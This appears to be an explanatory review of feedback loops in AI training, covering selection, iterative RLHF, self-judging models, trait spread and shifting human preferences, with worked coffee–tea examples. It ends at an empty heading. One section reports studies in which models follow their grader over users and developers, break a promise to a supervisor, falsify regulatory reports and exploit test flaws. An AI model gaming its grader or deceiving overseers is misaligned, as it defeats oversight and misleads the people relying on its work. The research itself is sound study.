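The groups don't bargain, and whether the result is fair depends on $q$. If $q$ reflects how often people click, heavy users count for more than occasional ones. A developer can also set $q$ directly and so decide how much each group counts. The strength of each group's preference doesn't affect the result, because it multiplies the product by a constant and leaves the best $a$ unchanged. If group two can't drink coffee for medical reasons and group one only slightly prefers coffee to tea, the solution is still 60–40.

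The result also covers only mixtures of the two groups' favourites, so it can't show whether both groups would prefer a third option. Allowing for leakage, $a$ and $q$ match well when the favourites are clearly different. In a simulation, the typical gap between them was 13 percentage points when the ideals were one unit apart and less than one point when they were two units apart.

### What the experiments found

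Falahati and colleagues repeated Ferbach and colleagues' experiment with small photographs in ten classes, but made each choice follow one of several preferences, each favoring a different class. The table shows the results after 25 rounds when the preferences were equally common. Higher entropy means the pictures are spread more evenly across the classes, and a lower Fréchet distance means they are more realistic overall.

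| Number of preferences | Class entropy | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 100 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 78 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 64 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 45 |
| 5 | 1.69 | 36 |

An entropy of 1.10 is what three equally common classes would give, so two preferences preserved somewhat more than two classes.

Unequal groups did worse than the theory predicts. With a 60–40 split between two preferences, the entropy was 0.79. With a 70–30 split, it was only 0.04, so the minority's class had almost vanished. The theory for large pools with little leakage predicts that this class keeps about 30 percent of the pictures, which would give an entropy of at least 0.61. Small pools or errors in copying from one model to the next could explain the difference. Whatever the cause, a minority that makes 30 percent of the choices may not keep its share.

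The researchers then replaced the class preferences with three automatic scores that imitate human judgments of pictures. The Fréchet distance ended between 60 and 72 with a single score, between 52 and 58 with two, and near 44 with all three. Without the beauty score, the pictures became about as uniform in beauty as they did under selection by a single score. Diversity survived mainly in the qualities that some part of the selection rewarded.

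A test with Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, came closest to current practice. In each of 30 rounds, the model wrote 500 answers, automatic judges selected among them for helpfulness or safety, and the model trained on the winners. Selecting for only one of these goals made the answers worse on the other. Alternating at random between the two kept both scores competitive. It also kept the wording more varied, with about 60 percent of two-word sequences distinct, compared with 47 to 49 percent under either goal alone.

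The language model experiment shows that a loop can balance two goals, which is not quite the same as representing two groups of people. A single answer can be both helpful and safe, but it can't recommend only coffee to one group and only tea to another. All of these experiments also used automatic scores in place of human choosers.

### Narrowing within each group's favourites

Even when both groups keep their shares, the outputs still narrow within each group's favourites. Suppose group one only ever picks coffee but prefers espresso to cappuccino by 60 to 40, while group two only ever picks tea. With large pools, coffee's share settles at 60 percent, but espresso takes over among the coffee answers, as it would in a loop with a single preference. If espresso and cappuccino start out equally common, espresso makes up 98 percent of the coffee answers after ten rounds.

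Eventually, the model keeps one best answer per group, plus any exact ties. Falahati and colleagues prove that a group's favourites keep their original proportions only if the rewards are constant across them, which is unlikely because real answers differ in wording and quality.

More groups therefore mean more surviving answers, and Falahati and colleagues extend their theory to any finite number of groups. But if everyone has a slightly different favourite, many favourites lie close together, and a compromise can replace them.

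### When tastes average out

Zhao and colleagues also study raters with different tastes, but in their model the loop still ends with a single set of favourites. The different result comes from how they represent disagreement. They add random noise $\varepsilon$ to the reward and draw it separately for each output in the pool. It is as if a different person judged each answer. In large pools, only the average weight of an output then matters:

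$$Q(x) = e^{r(x)}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{\varepsilon(x)}\right], \qquad p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[Q]}$$

This is the formula for a single reward, with $Q$ in place of $e^{r}$, and the outputs with the highest $Q$ take over.

In the earlier example, 60 percent of the public give coffee a weight of 1 and tea a weight of 0.1, while the other 40 percent do the reverse. Coffee's average weight is 0.64 and tea's is 0.46. Each round therefore multiplies the odds of coffee by about 1.4, so coffee rises from 50 to 96 percent in ten rounds and eventually approaches 100 percent. If one person from the same public judges the whole pool each time, coffee levels off at 62 percent.

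How a developer collects feedback could therefore matter as much as whom the developer asks. Letting one person choose from a large pool of answers preserves differences between people, but selecting answers by ratings averages those differences out when different people rate different answers. Votes on a website may have the same averaging effect, because different users see different posts.

Averaging also favours divisive answers. If everyone gives one answer a reward of 0, and half of people give another answer +1 while the other half give it −1, both answers have an average reward of 0. But the divisive answer has an average weight of 1.54, compared with 1 for the other, because a reward of +1 raises the weight by more than a reward of −1 lowers it. With large pools, the divisive answer would grow from half of the outputs to almost 99 percent in ten rounds. Zhao and colleagues' proof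 for small pools doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the noise follows the same distribution for every output.

### Models that learn from each other

A model may also learn from the outputs of models that serve other users, which can make the models more alike even if nobody selects the outputs. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) fine-tuned two copies of the small language model Llama 3.2 1B, one on science questions and the other on school mathematics. Both also trained on a shared collection of books. In each later generation, half of each model's data was new text written by the two models ($s = 0.5$), and the rest came from its original data.

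After 15 generations, the science model's loss on mathematics had fallen from 2.0 to 1.4, and the mathematics model's loss on science had fallen from 3.7 to 3.0. Each model's loss on its own subject rose by only 0.1. But the average similarity between their answers to the science questions also rose, from 0.73 to 0.88. When the models trained only on their original data, it fell slightly, to 0.70. Exchanging outputs could therefore contribute to the similarity between today's models, although this experiment can't show how much.

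In the drink example, suppose one model's original data favours coffee 90 percent of the time and the other's 30 percent. If half of each model's data is an equal mixture of both models' outputs, the models settle at 75 and 45 percent. The average stays at 60 percent, but the gap shrinks from 60 points to 30.

Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) add human selection to such a system in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*. Each of their two models trains on real data, unselected outputs and human-selected outputs, and some of the outputs come from the other model. Each model has its own users, and its alignment is the average reward they give its outputs. The researchers study how giving one model more human-selected data affects each model's long-run alignment. They call the effect on that model self-influence and the effect on the other model cross-influence.

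With a single model, more selection by its own users normally improves its alignment. With two models, it can lower it. The formula for self-influence shows why. Let $c$ be the fraction of the model's training data that people selected, which equals $s$ if the model uses no unselected outputs. Then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial c} = \frac{1}{1-c}\; g^{\top} S\, h$$

Here $J$ is the model's long-run alignment, $h$ is the direction in which the selected data pushes the model's parameters, and $g$ is the direction that would please its users most. The matrix $S$ describes how the push changes after passing through the other model and back. For cross-influence, an additional matrix translates the push into a change in the other model, and $g$ is the direction that would please the other model's users most.

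Selection can backfire if $h$ points away from $g$, because the selected data includes choices by the other model's users. More selection helps a model's users only while the selected data suits them better than the real data it replaces. Suppose one model's users always choose coffee, the other's always choose tea, and 60 percent of the real data favours coffee. If the coffee drinkers made 80 percent of the choices in the first model's selected data, raising $s$ from 0.5 to 0.6 increases that model's coffee share from 70 to 72 percent. If they made only half of those choices, the same change lowers the share from 55 to 54 percent.

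Zhang and colleagues found this pattern with two image generators, one whose simulated users preferred warm colours and one whose users preferred cool ones. They added 2,000 selected pictures per round to the warm model's 8,000 training pictures, raising $s$ from 0.5 to 0.6. The added pictures improved the warm model's alignment when at most 30 percent of its synthetic pictures came from the cool model. At the largest share tested, they lowered the warm model's alignment and raised the cool model's. When both models depended heavily on each other, neither satisfied its users, and extra selection made little difference.

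Influence also depended on how much each model copied the other. For the same share of cool pictures in the warm model's data, extra selection helped the warm model more when the cool model relied heavily on the warm one, because the cool model's pictures then carried much of the warm users' taste back to them.

The matrix $S$ can reverse the effect of selection even if the selected data initially pushes the model in the right direction. Zhang and colleagues give an example with a text model and an image model in which the angle between $h$ and $g$ is 45 degrees, yet the long-run effect is negative. However, repeated training would never reach the long-run state they calculate, because one component of any deviation from it grows about 1.6-fold with each pass through both models.

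A simpler example does settle. Suppose users want friendly answers, and their choices make a chatbot's answers one unit friendlier but one unit shorter. A second chatbot learns from these answers and becomes 1.5 units less friendly for each unit of length lost. If the first chatbot copies the second apart from the direct effect of selection, it ends up half a unit less friendly than before. Its users chose friendlier answers each time, but their choices added less friendliness than the first chatbot lost by copying the second. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues with 24 dimensions, the reversal affected only the other model. Its alignment rose with more selection when the models interacted weakly and fell when they interacted strongly.

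These formulas apply only if the models settle. Zhang and colleagues prove that they do if each model's training data includes enough real data and the loss function has a single minimum. Large neural networks don't meet the second condition, but the image generators still appeared to settle within 54 rounds. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the change in alignment, compared with training on real data alone, grows at most in proportion to $s$, as long as $s$ stays low enough for the models to settle.

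Influence between models can also go unnoticed if each model is tested only on its own task. In one experiment, one copy of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B summarised long articles and another paraphrased short texts. Each was trained only on data from the other's task. Each copy's scores on its own task hardly changed, but by its own users' standards it improved on the kind of text the other copy handled.

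## What happens when the judge is also shaped by the loop?

The selectors in the earlier examples kept the same preferences from round to round, but the judges that developers use in training often change. Many developers retrain the reward model on outputs of the policy it scores, and some replace human raters with a language model. A change in the policy can then change the judge, and the next policy learns from the changed judge.

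### Retraining the reward model

RLHF often pushes the policy towards kinds of answers that were rare in the reward model's training comparisons. The reward model predicts too high a reward for some of these answers, and training favours those. The predicted reward keeps rising while people like the answers less, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Iterative RLHF is the usual remedy. In each round, the current policy writes new answers, people compare them, and developers retrain the reward model on the comparisons before training the policy again. Because the answers come from the current policy, the new data covers the errors it is exploiting. Suppose the first reward model overrates cheerful replies that never name a drink. The policy learns to write them, people reject them in the next batch, and the retrained reward model scores them lower.

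*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this procedure on AlpacaFarm, a controlled benchmark, and found that over-optimisation tended to decrease over the rounds as the reward models came closer to the true preferences. The gains shrank with each round. Restarting every round from the base policy was robust but limited how much the model could improve. Policies that started from other points often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

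Restarting also limits narrowing when the reward model is exactly right. With a 60–40 preference for coffee and $\beta = 1$, a policy that restarts from 60 percent coffee each round always ends at 69 percent. If every round starts from the previous policy instead, the loop works like selection from very large pools, and coffee reaches 99 percent after ten rounds.

As the policy narrows, the reward model also gets fewer comparisons that include the minority's answer, so it becomes less reliable about that answer as the answer disappears. Suppose people compare 1,000 random pairs of the policy's answers. When coffee's share is 50 percent, about 500 pairs contain both drinks, which is enough to estimate the 60–40 preference to within about two percentage points. When coffee's share is 98 percent, only about 39 pairs contain both, and there is roughly a one in ten chance that people choose tea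 in most of them.

### The effect that standard training leaves out

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that iterative RLHF has a flaw that retraining alone doesn't repair. Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's parameters and $\phi$ for the reward model's. The policy's answers determine the comparisons, and the comparisons determine the retrained reward model, so its parameters are a function of the policy, $\phi^*(\theta)$. If $J$ is the usual RLHF objective, the quantity at stake is $F(\theta) = J(\theta, \phi^*(\theta))$, and the chain rule splits its gradient in two:

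$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

The first term is the effect of changing the answers while the reward model stays fixed. The second, which the paper calls parameter steering, is the effect of changing the answers on the reward model's future scores. Standard algorithms such as PPO compute only the first term, so they treat the reward model as if it never changed. In game theory, the full problem is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader (here the policy) moves first and takes into account how a follower (the reward model) will respond.

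The second term amounts to a bonus or a penalty on each answer:

$$\tilde r(y) = r_{\phi^*}(y) + \bar g \cdot \mathcal{I}(y)$$

The influence function $\mathcal{I}(y)$ gives the direction in which the reward model's parameters would move if answer $y$ had slightly more weight in its training. The vector $\bar g$ gives the direction in which changing those parameters raises the policy's average reward fastest. An answer therefore gets a bonus if training the reward model on it would raise the policy's average reward.

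Computing this exactly is impractical for large models, so Gauthier and colleagues approximate it by asking only how training on an answer would change that answer's own score. For a reward model that learns true utilities $U$ by minimising squared error, the approximation is

$$-\,\bigl(r_\phi(y) - U(y)\bigr)\,\bigl\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)\bigr\|^2$$

The first factor is the reward model's error, and the second measures how strongly one training step on the answer would change that answer's score. The correction lowers the reward for overrated answers and raises it for underrated ones. Suppose the cheerful reply has a predicted reward of 5 and a true utility of 2, while the coffee suggestion has 4 for both. Standard training picks the cheerful reply. If the correction is half the error, the cheerful reply drops to 3.5 and training picks the coffee suggestion, which stays at 4. The paper calls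 training with this correction foresighted policy optimization, or FPO.

The approximation is safer than the exact formula in one respect. Its sign is always opposite to the error, so it never gives an overrated answer a bonus. The exact term can do so if correcting that answer's score happens to raise the scores of the policy's other answers, because it counts the policy's future reward, which is not the same as what people like. Gauthier and colleagues, however, describe a policy that takes its full influence into account as naturally self-correcting.

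### Alignment collapse in two simulations

Without the second term, the policy keeps finding overrated answers and retraining never catches up, which the paper calls alignment collapse. By the time retraining has lowered one score, the policy has moved to another region where the scores are wrong.

In the simplest test, an "answer" is a list of 50 numbers, and only the first three matter to people. Their liking for an answer peaks at 10 when each of those three equals 2 and the other 47 equal 0. The reward model is linear, so it can't represent a peak. If it scores 2 above 0, it must score 4 above 2. Over 300 rounds of standard training, the policy put more and more into the 47 irrelevant numbers, which kept the predicted reward high while people's actual liking fell. With the correction, the policy settled close to the peak.

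A second simulation used ten numbers, and its reward model was a small neural network with two layers of 32 units. The policy supplied five new answers per round for 4,000 rounds, and the reward model trained on the latest 50. Standard training moved towards the optimum and then drifted away, while FPO reached it.

Two simpler changes also helped standard training. Widening the network's layers to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse. Keeping every earlier answer in the reward model's training data worked almost as well, although extending its memory from 1 answer to 500 did not reliably help. The second result resembles the accumulation experiments on model collapse, where keeping old data stopped each generation from passing on its errors in full. Both results suggest that alignment collapse is mainly a danger for judges that are too simple for the preferences they model or that forget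 what they have learned. Real reward models are far larger than the ones tested here, but they also have to model human preferences, which are far more complicated than the single peak in these experiments.

### The test on Llama

Gauthier and colleagues then ran the loop on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters, for 500 rounds with one prompt per round. In each round, the policy wrote eight answers of at most 32 tokens ($K = 8$) and learned to imitate the highest-scoring one. The reward model trained on a comparison between that answer and one from a frozen copy of the same Llama model. The frozen copy also stood in for the human raters.

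Standard training chose the winner by predicted reward alone. One version of FPO added a correction based on the stand-in raters' real preferences. A second version, called lookahead, estimated the error in the predicted reward from the reward model's latest update, assuming that a score that had just fallen had probably been too high. After training, another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the trained models' answers on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

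| Comparison | First wins | Second wins | Ties | First's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with raters' preferences vs standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO vs standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with raters' preferences vs lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The first row overstates what a developer could gain, because that version consulted the raters about every candidate. A developer who could do that could simply let the raters pick the winner. Lookahead is the practical version, and its advantage is small and comes from a single training run. If there were no real difference, a result at least that good would occur about 3 percent of the time. However, the estimate behind lookahead worked well, matching the sign of the true error for 93 percent of candidates. Neither version reduced the model's general knowledge, since all three models scored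 about 49 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

The theory assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction and has exactly one minimum. Otherwise, retraining might not lead to a single, well-defined reward model. Gauthier and colleagues checked this assumption in their neural network simulation and found that it failed at all 81 points they examined, though the approximate correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as one that accounted for the curvature. In the Llama experiment, they trained only the reward model's final layer. This makes the loss convex, so the theory fits better, but the judge can then only reweight fixed features, and collapse is most likely with limited judges of this kind.

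### When the judge is a language model

The stand-in raters in that experiment are an example of AI feedback, in which a model's judgments replace people's. Their "true utility" was the average log-probability per token that the frozen Llama model assigned to an answer, plus a constant and with extreme values cut off, so more predictable answers scored higher. This judge was a copy of the policy's starting model. Part of FPO's success on TruthfulQA may therefore come from keeping the policy close to that starting model, which already answered more truthfully than an over-optimised one.

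A judge of this kind favours its own writing almost by definition, because a model mostly produces text to which it assigns high probability. ForTIFAI reports this tendency in fine-tuned models. Models that share training data probably also assign high probability to one another's text. Human raters favour typical text too, but typicality is only one of several influences on their ratings, whereas it determines this judge's entire reward.

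Developers can instead ask a judge for a verdict in words, as Gauthier and colleagues did with Qwen3.5-9B. This avoids scoring by probability, but the judge can have other biases, such as favoring an answer because of its position. Gauthier and colleagues therefore shuffled the order of the two answers for each question.

In the loops so far the AI judge stayed frozen. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024) goes further and uses the model being trained as its own judge, so every update to the policy also updates the judge. Gauthier and colleagues leave that case to future work, but a simplified version is easy to calculate. Let the reward be the model's own log-probability, $r_t(y) = \log p_t(y)$, and let selection use large pools. Each round then gives

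$$p_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; p_t(y)\,e^{\log p_t(y)} = p_t(y)^2$$

Each round multiplies the odds of coffee by 1.5 if the judge is frozen, and squares them if the model judges itself. The table shows the percentage of suggestions that are coffee, starting from a model that suggests it 60 percent of the time. The middle column would be the same with human judges who prefer coffee 60 to 40.

| Round | Frozen copy of the first model as judge | Current model as judge |
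|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 69 | 69 |
| 2 | 77 | 84 |
| 3 | 84 | 96 |
| 4 | 88 | 99.8 |

The self-judging loop can drift toward one answer even when people have no preference. Suppose people like both drinks equally and the first model suggests coffee 51 percent of the time. If the model judges itself, it suggests coffee more than 99 percent of the time after seven rounds. With the frozen judge, that takes 114 rounds. Reference data limits the drift in both loops. If half of each generation's data comes from people who answer coffee 60 percent of the time ($s = 0.5$), coffee's share settles at 75 percent with the self-judging model and 68 percent with the frozen judge.

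The judge's scores would make the loss of variety look like an improvement in quality. The average reward in this loop is the average of $\log p_t(y)$, which is the negative of the model's entropy, so it rises as variety falls, from −0.67 to −0.16 in three rounds. A real self-rewarding model judges helpfulness or correctness, and its verdicts needn't track its own probabilities this closely, so the calculation is best read as the extreme case. When Ferbach and colleagues rewarded a classifier's confidence, measured quality also rose while variety fell.

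### Traits that spread alongside the reward

A judge can also change features of the answers that it never scores. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average of a trait changes under selection. If $z(y)$ measures some trait of an answer and selection uses large pools, the equation takes a simple form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[z] = \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[z] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{p_t}(e^{r},\, z)}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

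A trait becomes more common if it tends to occur in answers with high reward, whatever the reason. Suppose a model suggests coffee and tea equally often, and puts an emoji in 30 percent of its coffee answers and 10 percent of its tea answers. People prefer coffee by 60 to 40 and don't care about emojis. One round of selection raises the share of answers with an emoji from 20 to 22 percent, and the share approaches 30 percent as coffee answers replace tea answers. The general equation has a second term for changes during copying, which is zero here because each model copies perfectly.

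The researchers first tested the idea on a simple policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, and the researchers constructed traits that correlated with that quality but did not affect the reward. Under GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, positively correlated traits spread and negatively correlated ones declined. The researchers then applied the equation to small language models.

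*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It splits the change in a trait's frequency into the effects of separate training pressures, so that researchers can measure which pressures make unwanted traits more common. One such trait may be reasoning about what the grader, the automated process that scores the answers, will reward.

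*Physics of RL*, an earlier analysis of a toy model, proposes that more diverse training makes reasoning about reward more likely to emerge. A habit such as writing short functions may earn reward on some programming tasks and lose it on others, so its covariance with reward averages out over a varied set of tasks. Attention to the grader, however, can earn reward on nearly all of them. In the toy model, reasoning about reward can be very rare at the start of training and still dominate by the end if the training tasks are diverse enough.

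### Models that follow their grader

This trait is hard to detect because a model that does what the grader rewards behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separates the two by changing what a model has learned about its grader.

They fine-tune two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as blog posts and internal memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. Neither set describes how AI models behave, so there is no behaviour to imitate. If the first copy then writes more comprehensions than the second, the model is following the grader's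 preferences over the users'.

It matters that the documents state an opposing preference, because when they described only one party's taste, a model trained to please someone else often inferred that the other party shared that taste, and adopted the style anyway. When the documents stated both preferences, the method mostly identified the right party in three test models, which the researchers had trained to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

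Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The model's tendency to follow the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests and three matters of style, rose between the early and late checkpoints, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or (fictional) European law. The model's choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests, but results were mixed on the other two.

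They then studied honesty instead of style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it did.

| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it received any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing the task made little difference. Learning that the grader rewards honesty nearly stopped the behaviour, which means the model's honesty depended on what it had learned about its grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

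All four checkpoints come from one run, so they show a change within one model's training, not across generations of a loop. They are still relevant to a loop in which the judge drifts. Selection moves an ordinary model towards a judge's new taste gradually, as in the tables of coffee shares, but a model that has learned to follow its grader could switch as soon as it learns that the taste has changed. In this experiment, the model got that information from text written by a language model, which is also what a recursive loop trains on.

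Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. After gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published weights, learned to exploit flaws in its tests, it followed the grader's preferences in list-building far more than before. The average gap between the two copies grew from 33 to 86 percentage points, and for another model, Kimi K2.5, from 2 to 15.

The rise during ordinary training may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 has published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks. If the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* is right, the range of training tasks could explain the difference, but the two results alone can't show that.

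Behavior that spreads from one kind of task to another can also be beneficial. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, 2026) used reinforcement learning to reward beneficial traits directly in realistic scenarios. The trained models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains outside the training, and the gains persisted when testers tried to undo them with adversarial pressure.

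## Do people's own preferences shift with the models?

Developers rely on new human comparisons to correct a drifting reward model. This works only if people's preferences stay the same while the models change. But the people who judge answers also read them, write with them and learn from them, which may change what they prefer. If a model that always suggests coffee gives people a taste for coffee, their later judgments will reinforce the model's bias instead of correcting it.

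AI can also change what people write without changing what they think. This too affects the feedback loop, because developers treat human writing as reference data.

### Experiments on people

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided, and the rest had a GPT-3 writing assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions steered its suggestions toward arguing that social media is either good or bad for society, and 86 percent of the full-sentence suggestions took the intended side.

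Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), the average opinion in the posts moved by 0.29, or half a standard deviation. Haste explains part of this shift, which was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes.

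A survey after the task showed a smaller change in people's opinions. In the control group, 35 percent said social media was good for society, compared with 45 percent of those who had used the favourable assistant ($d = 0.22$). The critical assistant moved opinion by a similar amount in the other direction ($d = 0.19$). Few participants noticed the slant, and even among those whose views the assistant contradicted, only 30 percent found its suggestions unbalanced.

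Participants took the survey within minutes of using the assistant, so nobody knows whether the shift lasted. The assistant was also deliberately one-sided. An ordinary chatbot would probably have less effect in a single sitting, but people use ordinary chatbots for years.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants in which interacting with AI systems amplified people's biases significantly more than interacting with other people did. The paper attributes this to AI systems' tendency to exaggerate biases and to differences in how people perceive AI systems and other people. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) cautions that much of the evidence for such feedback comes from artificial laboratory tasks, such as sorting images into two classes.

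An assistant can change what people write even when no one has set it up to favor an opinion. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. A control group of 45 worked without AI, and the other 55 could use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. About half of the 55 had it write much of their essay, and these heavy users' essays were 68.9 percent more likely than the control group's to stay neutral. The heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were just as satisfied with them. Light users' essays resembled the control group's.

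The 68.9 percent figure is a relative increase between groups that were not formed at random. The researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but participants decided how much to use it, and people with weak opinions about money may have been more willing to let it write for them. If light users wrote neutral essays at the same rate as the control group, access alone made neutral essays about 34 percent more likely. With 100 participants, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

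A second test avoids this problem. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 students drafted essays on self-driving cars and revised them after comments from an expert. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The students had made small changes that took their essays in different directions, while the models made larger changes that mostly moved the essays towards support for self-driving cars. The models also removed 40 to 60 percent of the pronouns, which made the essays less personal. They sometimes changed the argument even when asked to correct only the grammar. One student concluded that America is perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, and Claude Haiku added that the country should wait until it can introduce them efficiently and enjoy their advantages.

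The models edited the essays without the students, so no student changed their mind in this test. But text edited this way can enter the reference data as human writing. If AI editing turned one in ten recommendations of tea into a recommendation of coffee, reference data from a public that prefers coffee 60–40 would show a 64–36 split.

### When people adapt to what the model shows them

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* puts this influence into equations. It describes each output $x$ by a list of features $\varphi(x)$ and people's taste by a vector $w_t$. The reward of an output depends on how well its features match that taste:

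$$r_t(x) = \tau\,\langle w_t, \varphi(x)\rangle$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly taste influences choice. Selection and training work as in the loops with fixed preferences, but after each round people's taste moves a fraction $b$ of the way towards the new model's average output:

$$w_{t+1} = (1-b)\,w_t + b\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{t+1}}[\varphi(x)]$$

The paper calls this adaptation rate $\beta$, but it has nothing to do with the $\beta$ in RLHF.

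With two drinks, no reference data and large pools, the loop reduces to two numbers. Let $a_t$ be coffee's share of the model's suggestions, and let $d_t$ be people's taste for coffee minus their taste for tea, which lies between −1 and 1. Then

$$\log\frac{a_{t+1}}{1-a_{t+1}} = \log\frac{a_t}{1-a_t} + \tau d_t, \qquad d_{t+1} = (1-b)\,d_t + b\,(2a_{t+1}-1)$$

Suppose coffee has a small lead in the model's suggestions and people start with no preference. Under the second equation, people develop a slight taste for coffee. Under the first, that taste increases coffee's share of the suggestions, which strengthens the taste further. Neither equation reduces coffee's share, so it approaches 100 percent however small the initial lead was.

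In the table, the model starts out suggesting coffee 51 percent of the time, and the public starts out indifferent between coffee and tea. Each round, people's taste moves a tenth of the way towards the model's average output ($b = 0.1$). Someone whose taste had adapted completely to coffee would choose it over tea 90 percent of the time ($\tau = 2.2$).

| Round | Coffee's share of suggestions (%) | How often people choose coffee over tea (%) |
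|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 50 |
| 5 | 52 | 51 |
| 10 | 59 | 53 |
| 15 | 82 | 61 |
| 20 | 99 | 75 |

If the first model had suggested tea 51 percent of the time, tea would have become the majority preference in the same way. If the public had stayed indifferent, coffee's share would have remained at 51 percent. Someone who surveyed people only in round 20 would find a clear majority for coffee and might conclude that the model had learned what people want.

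The loop can overturn a majority preference. Suppose people prefer coffee by 60 to 40, but the first model suggests tea 90 percent of the time. If preferences are fixed, coffee's share of suggestions rises from 10 to 87 percent in ten rounds. If people adapt at the rate in the table, coffee's share peaks at 18 percent. After ten rounds, the model suggests tea 99 percent of the time, and people prefer tea by about 74 to 26. If people adapt a tenth as fast, coffee still wins, because their choices shift the model toward coffee before its suggestions can shift their preferences to tea.

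When people's preferences shift with the model, any output can take over, whereas only the best-liked outputs can when preferences are fixed. The paper proves that once the model produces a single output and the public's taste matches it exactly, the loop never leaves that state. A model with ten possible answers therefore has at least ten possible end states, though with enough reference data there is only one.

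According to the abstract, the answer with an initial advantage eventually dominates, but the paper's theorem covers only loops that start close to the end state. For the theorem to apply to the drink example, the first model would have to suggest coffee more than 87.5 percent of the time, and people's taste would already have to be close to coffee. The two-drink calculation shows that a small lead is enough to dominate when there are only two answers. With more answers, the early leader can lose. For example, if a model suggests tea 40 percent of the time and espresso and cappuccino 30 percent each to people with no initial preference, the two coffees together pull people's taste away from tea because they have similar features.

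The equations also assume that exposure makes people like things more. But some people tire of an answer they see everywhere, or try not to sound like a chatbot. If taste instead moves away from the model's average output at the same rate, a small lead for either drink shrinks until the split is even again.

### What the co-evolution experiments tested

The researchers tested the loop with simulated preferences. In each of 20 rounds, an image generator made 10,000 pictures in the style of CIFAR-10, and simulated users selected 5,000 of them for further training. When the users initially preferred only airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10 percent to more than 95 percent. When they initially preferred only cats, cats came to dominate the output. The researchers repeated the test with GPT-2 and AG News, a collection of news texts on four topics. When users initially preferred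 sports, sports stories made up more than 90 percent of the output by the tenth round. Science and technology stories came to dominate when users initially preferred those.

These experiments show that different initial tastes lead to different results, but they hardly test co-evolution. Taste moved only 1 percent of the way towards the model's output per round, so the original taste still had 82 percent of the weight after 20 rounds. Ferbach and colleagues had already found that a fixed taste for airplanes also fills the output with airplanes. None of the experiments started from a small lead.

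In one variation, users' tastes moved 30 percent of the way toward the model's output each round, and airplanes came to dominate the output more slowly. The early output was still a mixture of ten classes, so adapting to it weakened users' preference for airplanes before airplanes had become common. Shifts in users' preferences can therefore delay the loss of diversity when the model's output is still varied.

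Real training was also much slower than the equations predict. With perfect copying and large pools, airplanes would reach about 94 percent after one round. In each of three runs, a second image generator reached only 58 to 59 percent after ten rounds. Real models would therefore probably need more rounds than the drink table shows.

### Counting the same evidence twice

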